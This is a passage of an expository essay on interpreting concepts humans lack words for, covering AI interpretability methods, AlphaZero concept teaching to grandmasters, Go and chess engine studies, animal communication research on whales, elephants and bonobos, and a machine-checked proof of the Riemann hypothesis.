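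The activity outside the J-space, more than 90 per cent of the model's total, is not necessarily beyond human language. Many of the patterns there concern grammar and other routine details. When the model continued a sentence that needed an adjective, it chose one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. The model had been using a distinction that every grammar book describes, without being ready to name it.

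The autoencoder's figure of 60 to 80 per cent can be much higher than the J-space figure without contradicting it, because the autoencoder's reconstructor is a large network. Given the description "a formal history of the Korean court", it can fill in the vocabulary, grammar and tone that usually go with such a text. The J-space figure counts only what a simple sum of word directions can reproduce. Neither figure measures how much of the model's processing people could understand.

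The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to give a model instructions hidden in a document) appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related. A reader who saw "dog", "man" and "bite" in the list could not tell who bit whom. At some positions the top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are seeing noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they fail to recognise.

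### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people invent words for model concepts that have no convenient name, building a vocabulary they share with models. They assume that models divide up the world differently from people, even where the same word seems to fit both. For example, a unit in a network that responds to positive and negative reviews may seem to track sentiment. A new name would remind researchers to check whether it works like the human concept, which they might take for granted if they called it "sentiment".

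They accept that a long description in existing words might do the same job as a new word. But they reply that people could also describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and then conversation would be slow and people could not easily form words like "houseboat". A good new word also has to leave out detail, because a word for the exact position of every chair around a table would almost never be useful again.

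To teach a model a new word, the researchers add an embedding for it and train only that embedding, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They use preference data, meaning records of which of several responses is better by some standard. The word then works like any other in a prompt. One new word lets the user control response length, and another makes responses more varied.

These two examples show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. This is the easier direction, because people already understand length and variety and can check whether the model has learned the word by counting words or comparing answers. A third word stands for the model's own standard of a good response. Hewitt and colleagues use it to see what kinds of response the model rates highly, much as someone might learn what a friend means by "cosy" from the rooms she picks out.

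Hewitt and colleagues point out that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. A model asked to define a new word can give a fluent definition that has little to do with how the word affects it. One could test the definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. If the responses change in the same way, the definition captures at least part of what the word does. If they don't, people may still be able to use the word to control the model reliably without knowing what it means.

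### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal for finding xeno-representations. Researchers can *designate* a pattern by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it, and then study it before anyone can say what it represents. The counting argument about possible descriptions can't show that a trained model contains such a representation, so a search has to begin with a particular pattern. The experiments on internal states suggest how it could proceed:

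1. *Locate the pattern.* It should appear reliably across different texts, and researchers should be able to tell when it is present and when it is absent.
2. *Change it, and compare with matched controls.* Researchers strengthen, weaken or remove the pattern and record what happens to the output. They then make equally large changes elsewhere in the same layers.
3. *Test descriptions of it.* Someone who has only a description predicts which new texts will activate the pattern and what changing it will do.

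The controls are necessary because almost any large change to a network will affect its output somehow. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, implanted a concept in a model's internal state and asked the model what it detected. It reported the concept in 54 per cent of trials. They switched off the 1 per cent of components that seemed most specialised in carrying J-space content from one position in the text to another, and the rate fell to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers didn't reduce the rate, so general damage alone doesn't explain the fall.

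Tests of descriptions need controls too. A description may seem successful only because it is better than a description of something unrelated, as in the 320 comparisons where the true description always did better. A harder test would compare it with a fluent description that has one important claim changed.

If a pattern passes the first two steps but every description fails the third, the method of description may be at fault. The verbalizer learned its style from summaries in ordinary English and can write only about 500 tokens, and the Jacobian lens can produce only single tokens. The pattern may also combine several familiar concepts that the researchers failed to separate, so no single description fits all of it. The choice of person also matters, because Hewitt and colleagues expect people to learn new concepts most easily when the concepts are just beyond what they already understand.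 For example, chess grandmasters have learned concepts from a program, but most players could not have followed those concepts.

One good description would show that a pattern is not a xeno-representation. Researchers can test only the descriptions that somebody has thought of, so even after a thousand failures, the next attempt might succeed.

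## Experiments in which people learn from a stronger player

A teacher can sometimes pass on a concept that nobody has managed to describe. Chess coaches often give a student several puzzles on one theme and let the student work out what the solutions have in common. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used this method with four grandmasters. The puzzles came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers did not know beforehand which ideas they would teach and had to find them in the program's internal states.

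### Finding an idea without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assume that there is often a reason for the preference, such as making the pieces more active, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in the network's internal states. They look for a list of numbers *v*, the *concept vector*, that gives the preferred line at least as high a score as the inferior line after every move:

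$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state after *t* moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the state after *t* moves of the inferior one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries, sets most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. If every entry were zero, *v* would still satisfy the conditions as written, so a working program has to exclude that case. When a plan is meant to avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality. The problem is *convex*, which means a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours.

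Suppose an internal state had only three numbers, and the preferred line led to (2, 5, 1) while the inferior line led to (2, 3, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) would score the preferred line higher, at 5 against 3, but so would (0, 0, −1), at −1 against −4. To narrow the choice of vector, the researchers add inferior lines that branch off later in the search.

They wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they used positions in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

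Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

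They then checked whether each concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They ran positions from both through the network and rebuilt the concept vector from the main directions in each set of internal states. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

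The second check compares games, not minds. If grandmasters understand an idea but rarely get to use it, it could still count as new.

### A bishop that takes the long way round

One of the surviving concepts appeared in a puzzle with White to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

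That pawn matters because three moves later, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. Players learn to avoid this exchange, since by the usual count a queen is worth 9 points and the knight and bishop together are worth 6. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero quietly moves the queen to d2. Five moves later White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king, which opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and after seeing the solution called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural".

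Schut and colleagues describe both solutions as a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit it is not immediately clear exactly what the two have in common. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new part was probably the combination. Edward's chess-playing child also had all the concepts needed to understand a resignation but could not follow the explanation, whereas the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's line once they saw it.

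### Before and after

The four players rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all are current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and each concept had different puzzles for the first and last phases:

1. The players solved about four puzzles per concept without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations.
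3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers never named the concepts or said which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The player who worked on the concept with the bishop and the queen went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on it. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, fell on two and stayed the same on three, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, but no set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and this average has a standard error below about 0.32. As a rougher check, if we leave out the three unchanged concepts and assume that rises and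 falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores would rise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

It is harder to say what the players learned. They may have picked up the specific concepts, or only that these puzzles tend to have strange, quiet solutions. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility and reply that elite players look for non-obvious moves anyway. The study could have tested it with a control group of other grandmasters, who would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles.

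The experiment with student networks did include such a control. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, the students that trained on a concept's positions also got better at random positions, so the examples taught them something general as well. The grandmasters could easily have learned something general from their examples too.

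The lack of a definition also makes it hard to tell what a player has learned. A player who solves two new puzzles out of four may have formed a concept that only partly overlaps with the vector, and nobody can compare the two directly. This doesn't matter much by the standard of usable meaning, since the players could find moves they had missed before, but it matters more for knowing whether they now share a concept with AlphaZero.

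Hewitt and colleagues, who want to invent words for machine concepts, take the result to show that the concepts were alien but learnable. The researchers who ran the experiment had already selected concepts that an earlier network could learn, so "learnable" needs qualifying. If the grandmasters did learn them, some of what AlphaZero had learned was opaque but not incomprehensible. The experiment provides little evidence about the rejected candidates. Many of them may have been noise, so their number doesn't measure how much human players could not learn.

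*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess. The paper examines a different chess network, which plays at about 2750 Elo from the usual starting position but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order. A concept from AlphaZero that depends on familiar arrangements of pieces might similarly be of little use in unfamiliar positions.

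In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to supply the missing explanations in words. Their method, BinProp, compares the continuations of two moves and has a language model look for properties that appear in one but not the other. They score an explanation by how well its ideas generalise to new positions. When they simply asked language models to explain a move, the models often described surface features of the board and scored poorly. BinProp nearly tripled the average score, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. Because the score is automatic, it doesn't show whether a person could learn from the explanations.

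### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had programs of this kind for ten years, far longer than the few hours the grandmasters had with AlphaZero's ideas. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that the program had estimated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The gap in ability soon widened. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for the later AlphaGo Zero, while no human has passed 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Professionals now routinely use such programs to study and to review their games.

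Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move, in percentage points, is

$$100-(\text{win rate after KataGo's move}-\text{win rate after the human move})$$

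so a move that costs the player 3 points of winning chances scores 97.

A game's novelty index is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. A game that first departs from known sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 20 scores 40. The index tends to fall over time because the number of known sequences keeps growing.

The quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Their novelty also rose sharply. The table gives the average quality of moves relative to ordinary moves from before superhuman programs existed, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

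| | The first new move in a game | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.61 | 0 |
| After | +0.50 | +0.60 |

The new moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6. The paper's title says that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty", but new moves were still slightly worse than other moves afterwards, though the disadvantage of leaving known sequences had become much smaller. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

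The researchers also tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves still showed the improvement. The improvement also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences, and in moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself, dated just before the change. Moves copied from such sequences would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

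These tests make it unlikely that rote memory explains everything, but they can't separate understanding from looser kinds of copying. A player might learn from a program that a certain shape in the corner tends to work, use it in a new position where it roughly fits, and score well without knowing why it works. Even a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be one that another program recommended. Players who understood the shape would make the same move in most games as players who had only copied it. To tell them apart, a researcher would need either positions in which the usual shape fails or the players' own reasons for their moves, and the game records contain neither.

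Comparing play before and after 2016 can't by itself establish that the programs caused the improvement, since other things may also have changed. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that help test this. In one, the improvement began only when a free program of this type came out in early 2017, and it reached about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The other study used a natural experiment in the Korean Army, where Go players had no access to such a program. They did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Access to the program therefore seems to matter, though the results are equally consistent with players understanding the program's moves and with players copying them.

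Some of the change in style may have started earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. They placed a stone at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area shifted, and repeated this many times. Areas whose forecasts moved together got a strong link, and the overall strength of the links gave a score they call tension. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until about 2008, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019. Modern players leave more of the board unsettled, as strong programs do.

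Cerioli and colleagues link the start of this rise to early search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. Their only evidence for the link is the timing, with about 150 games for each four-year period. They do have a good argument that general improvement doesn't explain the rise. Higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones, so if professionals had only become better in the ordinary way, tension should have fallen.

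The new style is also hard for people to handle. In even positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulated, while the programs' rates seemed to stay low. Players can apparently adopt a program's style without gaining its ability to handle the positions that result.

### Moves that a weaker partner can follow

Chess players have a similar problem when they play a move an engine recommends and then can't find the right continuation. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked whether an engine could choose moves that a weaker player could follow up. They call a strong player's action interpretable if a weaker player can carry on from it effectively. This is close to usable meaning, but with a move instead of a message.

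They tested it in two team games. In *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. In the main tests, the weak partner was Maia 1100, a network that imitates online players rated about 1100, roughly the 20th percentile. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that plays at around 3050 Elo.

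Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners to replace Leela on one of the teams. *Tree* searches ahead using Maia's move choices and evaluations. In tag team, *Expector* predicts the next two moves for each combination of players who might make them, and picks the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. *Attuned* is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams. The table shows the percentage of points each partner scored against Leela's team, where 50 is an even match, and how each partner's tag-team version did against Leela in ordinary chess.

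| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three beat Leela's team, although each loses heavily to Leela when playing alone. A good partner needs both strength and an idea of what the other player will do. Being weak and similar to the partner is not enough, as the last row shows.

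In the tag-team games, Expector played weaker moves than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 points of winning chances per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But Expector's Maia partner played better than Leela's, losing 3.37 points per move compared with 4.21.

Part of that difference comes from setting traps for the weak opposing player. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues made one version of Expector that only tried to help its partner and another that only tried to trick the opposing Maia. The helping version scored 57.0 per cent and the tricking version 62.5. So an engine built for its partner to follow does help that partner more than a stronger engine does, but by less than the full version's score of 66.5 suggests. In hand and brain, Tree had the best result even though its Maia partner played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen alone. Tree's advantage seems to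 have come from the opponents' mistakes.

The benefit also depended on how well the engine could predict its partner. The researchers paired Expector with 23 networks that each imitate a particular online player, and Expector predicted their moves using a general model of players with a similar rating. Its median score was 53.3 per cent, and it scored significantly above 50 per cent with 18 of them. The Expector built for Maia scored only 44.0 per cent when paired with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which played at Maia's level but in a very different style. Matching Maia's skill was not enough without similar habits, much as two expert Hanabi agents could fail together because they had learned different conventions.

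All of these weak partners were programs. Maia imitates people's moves, including their mistakes, but it doesn't learn from its partner during a match. A person might get better at following Leela after a few games together, which would reduce the advantage of an engine designed to be followed. Hamade and colleagues propose experiments with human players as the next step.

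## Field studies of animal communication

The AI systems in the experiments so far learned from material that people made, or at least played games that people invented. Wild animals are the only communicators people encounter whose signals developed independently of human language.

Recordings alone can reveal structure in animal signals, such as which sounds recur and in what order. To find out what a signal means to the animals, researchers also need to know how the animals respond to it. Complex structure is a poor guide to meaning. Rendell (2024), in *Are we really about to talk to whales?*, says that there is better evidence for complex sequencing rules in the song of Bengalese finches than in the clicks of sperm whales, but that no headlines claim people will soon talk with finches.

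### Click patterns in sperm whales

Sperm whales exchange *codas*, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists had sorted codas by the number and timing of their clicks into about 150 types worldwide, 21 of them in the Caribbean. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, re-examined 8,719 codas recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. They came from at least 60 whales in a clan of about 400. The researchers described each coda by four features:

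- *Rhythm* is the relative spacing of the clicks, which falls into 18 patterns.
- *Tempo* is the coda's overall duration, which clusters around five values.
- *Rubato* is a gradual lengthening or shortening over several codas in a row.
- *Ornamentation* is an extra click at the end, which about 4 per cent of codas have.

The whales seem to notice some of the variations in each other's codas. When two whales' codas overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. After a coda with an extra click, the other whale was also more likely to join in, pause or stop. But the extra click may not have caused the change. A whale about to dive might add a click, and its companion might fall silent because it is about to dive too.

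Eighteen rhythms, five tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato (longer, shorter or steady) give 540 possible codas. If all were equally likely, each would convey about 9 bits, compared with 4.4 bits for the 21 traditional types. That is an upper limit, since the whales don't use every combination. Sharma and colleagues found at least 143 in frequent use, which would allow about 7 bits if all were equally common. These figures measure information in Shannon's sense, so they would be the same if the codas meant nothing. They are also not very encouraging about whether translation is possible, since the error bounds that Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantee little for a few hundred possible messages, unless whales also combine codas into longer messages.

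Sharma and colleagues call their inventory a "phonetic alphabet". Rendell objects that there is no evidence that whales use the different tempos in complex sequences like those of human language. He finds the matching of durations exciting because it fits the view that codas help whales to bond. Animals from fireflies to wrens synchronise their displays, and he suggests that music may be a better comparison than language.

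### Clicks compared with vowels

All four features concern when the clicks occur. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) looked at how the clicks sound. They got the idea from a neural network trained to invent realistic codas that carried information. Click frequencies turned out to matter in the invented codas, so the researchers examined them in real ones. They cut out the silences between clicks and looked for *formants*, bands of frequency that a resonating space strengthens. In human speech, formant positions distinguish "ah" from "ee".

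Beguš and colleagues studied 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags. Some codas, which they called *a*-codas, had one formant below 10,000 Hz, at about 5,800 Hz. Others, the *i*-codas, had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. In 78 per cent of codas, every click was of the same type. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that whales control the difference, perhaps by changing the shape of an air sac in the nose.

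However, a coda is so short that anything that changes slowly, such as the whale's depth or level of excitement, would also tend to make the clicks within it alike. Depth has a correlation of 0.59 with the frequency of the strongest peak, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Beguš and colleagues reply that both types occur at many depths. A whale can also switch type from one coda to the next, often within seconds, which is a better reason to doubt that depth explains the pattern.

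The evidence that all whales share the pattern is weaker than it looks. The researchers left out three whales that had produced no *i*-codas, saying they had too few recordings of them. For each remaining whale, they chose the automatic classifier settings that best reproduced labels one of them had assigned by hand. The reported agreement of 80 to 100 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would have done with fixed settings.

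Other biologists raised further objections in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, where Rendell called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". Each click consists of several pulses, and he thinks these could produce ripples in a recording that look like formants. The pulses are about 3.1 milliseconds apart, so overlapping pulses would produce ripples about 320 Hz apart, whereas the two formants of an *i*-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart. This counts against his explanation, but an echo arriving 0.35 milliseconds late, after travelling about half a metre further through water, could produce the wider spacing. Echoes inside a sperm whale's head might do this, and the calculation does not rule them out. Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings but had not yet published that work.

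Stephanie King, who also studies marine mammals, suspected that the pattern reflects arousal, or how alert or relaxed the whale is. Shane Gero, one of the researchers, agreed that it might encode an emotional state. If so, the pattern could still be useful to other whales, as a tense voice is to a human listener, even if it doesn't work like a vowel.

A follow-up study, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), claims closer parallels with speech. It reports that *a*-codas are generally longer than *i*-codas, that *i*-codas come in a short and a long form, and that the baseline length differs between whales. *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026) reports that the two types occur equally often in the clan's most common coda, two spaced clicks followed by three quick ones, while *a*-codas are more common in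 other patterns.

The fifth finding is that when the first or last click of a coda doesn't match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda. The researchers compare this to coarticulation, in which speech sounds affect their neighbours, as when the "d" in "handbag" almost disappears. But a slow physical change that happened to fall near the edge of a coda might have a similar effect. The study used recordings from the same Dominica project, so it does not independently test the artefact objection.

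Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, used a different collection, of 1,952 codas. They used programs to sort single clicks and whole codas separately by sound. The kinds of click in a coda, combined with its timing, predicted the kind of coda better than timing alone. This is unsurprising, because the sound of a coda is partly the sound of its clicks. The recordings also lacked reliable information about which whale was calling. Sinha and Chavan say that their categories are computational labels, and nobody has verified that whales hear them as different.

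The best-established meaning of codas is social. Different clans use different coda types, and Rendell reports that the dialects of sperm whales in the Pacific differ more where clans have more contact, which suggests that the dialects work as ethnic markers. Nobody has shown that any coda refers to a thing or event, such as a squid or a dive. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, the group behind most of this research, told Kemeny that his team was starting to use the whales' sounds to predict simple behaviour such as diving. Such predictions would be useful, but they don't establish what the whales tell one another. Heavy breathing lets us predict that a runner will soon stop, although the runner isn't announcing it. Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that whales shortened the gaps between clicks when vessels were around. The whales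 might have been commenting on the ships, or they might have been stressed or trying to be heard.

### Testing meaning by playback

In a *playback experiment*, researchers play a recorded call to an animal through a loudspeaker and compare its responses to the call and to a control. The control should differ from the call only in the feature they want to test. If they want to know whether a call warns of danger, for instance, silence is a poor control, because any sudden noise might make an animal look up.

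*Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls* (Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser, 2016) tests whether the order of calls matters to Japanese tits. These birds have one call that makes other tits look around for danger and another that makes them approach. When the researchers played the two calls in their usual order, the birds did both. As a control, the researchers played the same calls in reverse order, and the birds rarely did both. Since both recordings contained the same sounds, the order must have mattered to the birds.

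Rendell counts more than 600 playback studies on birds. Whales are much harder to test. Sharma and colleagues did no playback, but they say it will be needed to find out what codas mean. They also warn that researchers first need to understand a coda's structure well enough to change one feature without changing the others, and that the experiments could have lasting effects on an already very vulnerable population.

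### Names in elephants

Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) combined recordings with playback in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*. They analysed 469 rumbles from 101 callers to 117 receivers in Kenya. A program trained on the sound of the calls identified the intended receiver 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent when the researchers gave it meaningless data. It was wrong about most calls, but elephants might not use a name in every call, just as people don't.

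The researchers then played calls to 17 elephants. Each heard one call originally addressed to it and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. On average, the elephants approached the loudspeaker and called back sooner when the call had been meant for them. Because both calls came from the same caller, recognising a familiar voice can't explain the difference.

Dolphins and parrots can address one another by imitating the other animal's characteristic call. The elephants did not seem to rely on imitation, which makes their calls more like human names. But Pardo and colleagues could not isolate the part of a rumble that served as the name, so they could not play a name by itself or put it into another call. It is also uncertain whether different elephants use the same name for the same individual. Each caller might instead have its own nickname for each companion, which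 would still identify the receiver if the companion learned to recognise it.

### Combined calls in bonobos

In *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo vocal system*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) asked whether bonobos combine calls to form larger meanings. They recorded 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each, they noted about 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened afterwards. They then placed calls from similar situations close together, much as embeddings do with words from similar contexts.

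Berthet and colleagues could then compare the position of a combination of calls with the positions of its parts. In the simplest kind of combination, each part adds its own meaning, so a "bald baker" is someone who is bald and is a baker. In the other kind, one part modifies the other, so a "terrible baker" is someone who is bad at baking but not necessarily a terrible person. They found four combinations whose meanings seemed to depend on their parts, and in three of them one call appeared to modify the other. Many researchers had thought that only human language did this.

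The researchers did not play recorded calls to bonobos, so the study shows how the calls relate to situations, not what other bonobos take them to mean. For example, if bonobos tend to give two calls together at tense moments, the tension might explain both the calls and what happens next. A reversed-order test like the one with the tits would be a natural next step. The method also depends on the list of 300 features, so it can only place a call according to things the observers thought to write down.

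### Conditions for a two-way exchange

Successful playback shows only that an animal responds to a signal, which is much less than a conversation. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) sets a higher standard. According to the summary in The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?*, a program would have to use the animal's own signals, do so in a variety of contexts, and get a measurable response as if the animal were communicating with its own kind. Producing convincing calls is not enough, because a program can learn to do so from the statistics of recordings without anyone knowing what the calls mean.

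Several projects have met one or two of these conditions. The elephant experiment used the animals' own calls, and the elephants responded as one would expect them to respond to another elephant, but it tested only one function of those calls. In the humpback study that Rendell discusses, a whale answered a recorded call with a similar one and then lost interest. The researchers described this as conversing, but Rendell rejects that description. *The Relevance of Human Whistled Languages* reports that captive dolphins have imitated computer-generated whistles and used them in suitable situations, such as when playing with the toy paired with a whistle. This is a kind of exchange, but it fails the first condition because people invented the signals.

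Honeybees may be the best case. Their waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of food, and around 1990 Axel Michelsen and colleagues built a mechanical bee that could send real bees towards a chosen place. It used the bees' own signal and got an appropriate response, but it recruited fewer bees than a live dancer would and could communicate about only one subject. No project appears to have met all three conditions by late 2026. The Project CETI studies of codas analyse recordings and do not yet test any of the conditions.

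Communicating with animals about a variety of subjects may be the hardest condition to meet, and better technology might not help. Yovel and Rechavi point out that animals communicate mostly about a limited set of things, such as alarm and courtship. If a species has no signals for other subjects, even a perfect translator would not let people discuss them with it.

### What observers can recognise

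Being able to observe an animal's surroundings seems to matter at least as much for interpreting its signals as having a similar body. People can interpret an alarm call because they can see the hawk and know what it is to avoid being eaten. Similar social lives also seem to help, since elephants, like people, live in families and have reason to call a particular relative. Bees have very different bodies and senses from ours, but people could still work out their dance because they could measure where the food was. Sperm whales are much closer relatives of ours, but they spend much of their lives in deep water, where observers can rarely see what they are doing.

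The meanings found so far are a biased sample, because researchers found names, warnings and combinations of calls partly by looking for them. Yovel and Rechavi warn that people will always interpret animals through the human *umwelt*, the world as we perceive it through our own senses and needs. Pierucci and colleagues make the same complaint about research on neural networks. Beguš and colleagues argue that a network can help because human biology does not bias it. Their network did lead them to a feature that biologists had neglected, but they then described it as a vowel, a category from human speech.

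Rendell draws the opposite conclusion from human ability, arguing that people are so good at detecting language that we would probably have found one in whales by now if they had it. This is a fair argument against whales having a language much like ours, but a weaker one against their having meanings that depend on senses we lack. It is unclear how far a difference in senses limits understanding. Goldwasser and colleagues note that some people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. But those people learned the words from sighted speakers of their own language, and biologists have no comparable teacher for whale communication.

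Playback experiments can reveal a distinction that researchers have no word for. Researchers play one kind of call until an animal stops reacting, then switch to another. If the animal starts to react again, it can tell the two apart. Playing whales *a*-codas and *i*-codas matched for timing and loudness would test whether they respond to the difference, which critics say nobody has seen them do. A renewed reaction would be good evidence that they hear the difference, but researchers would then have to vary the situation as well as the sound to learn what it conveys.

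## Mathematical proofs that were checked before they were understood

A computer program can confirm every step of a proof written out in enough detail, and nobody has to understand why the theorem is true. This gives mathematicians a much better check than biologists have when they interpret a whale's coda, which they can test only by watching how whales react.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of code long. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments. A day after the release, the maintainers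 of the proof-checking software announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, the one Alpöge used, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an object that must meet it. For example, an even number is twice some whole number, so to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one must supply, for any whole numbers *a* and *b*, a whole number *c* such that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c*. The proof gives *c* = *a* + *b* and cites the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), from Mathlib, Lean's library of proved results. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that the rule has exactly the form this step needs. If the proof gave *c* = *ab* instead, the kernel would reject it.

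The kernel checks only the finished proof and does not search for one, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof, just as it doesn't matter how Alice found the factors she sends Bob.

The kernel could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Several of these checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few duplicate checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors.

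### Whether it is the right theorem

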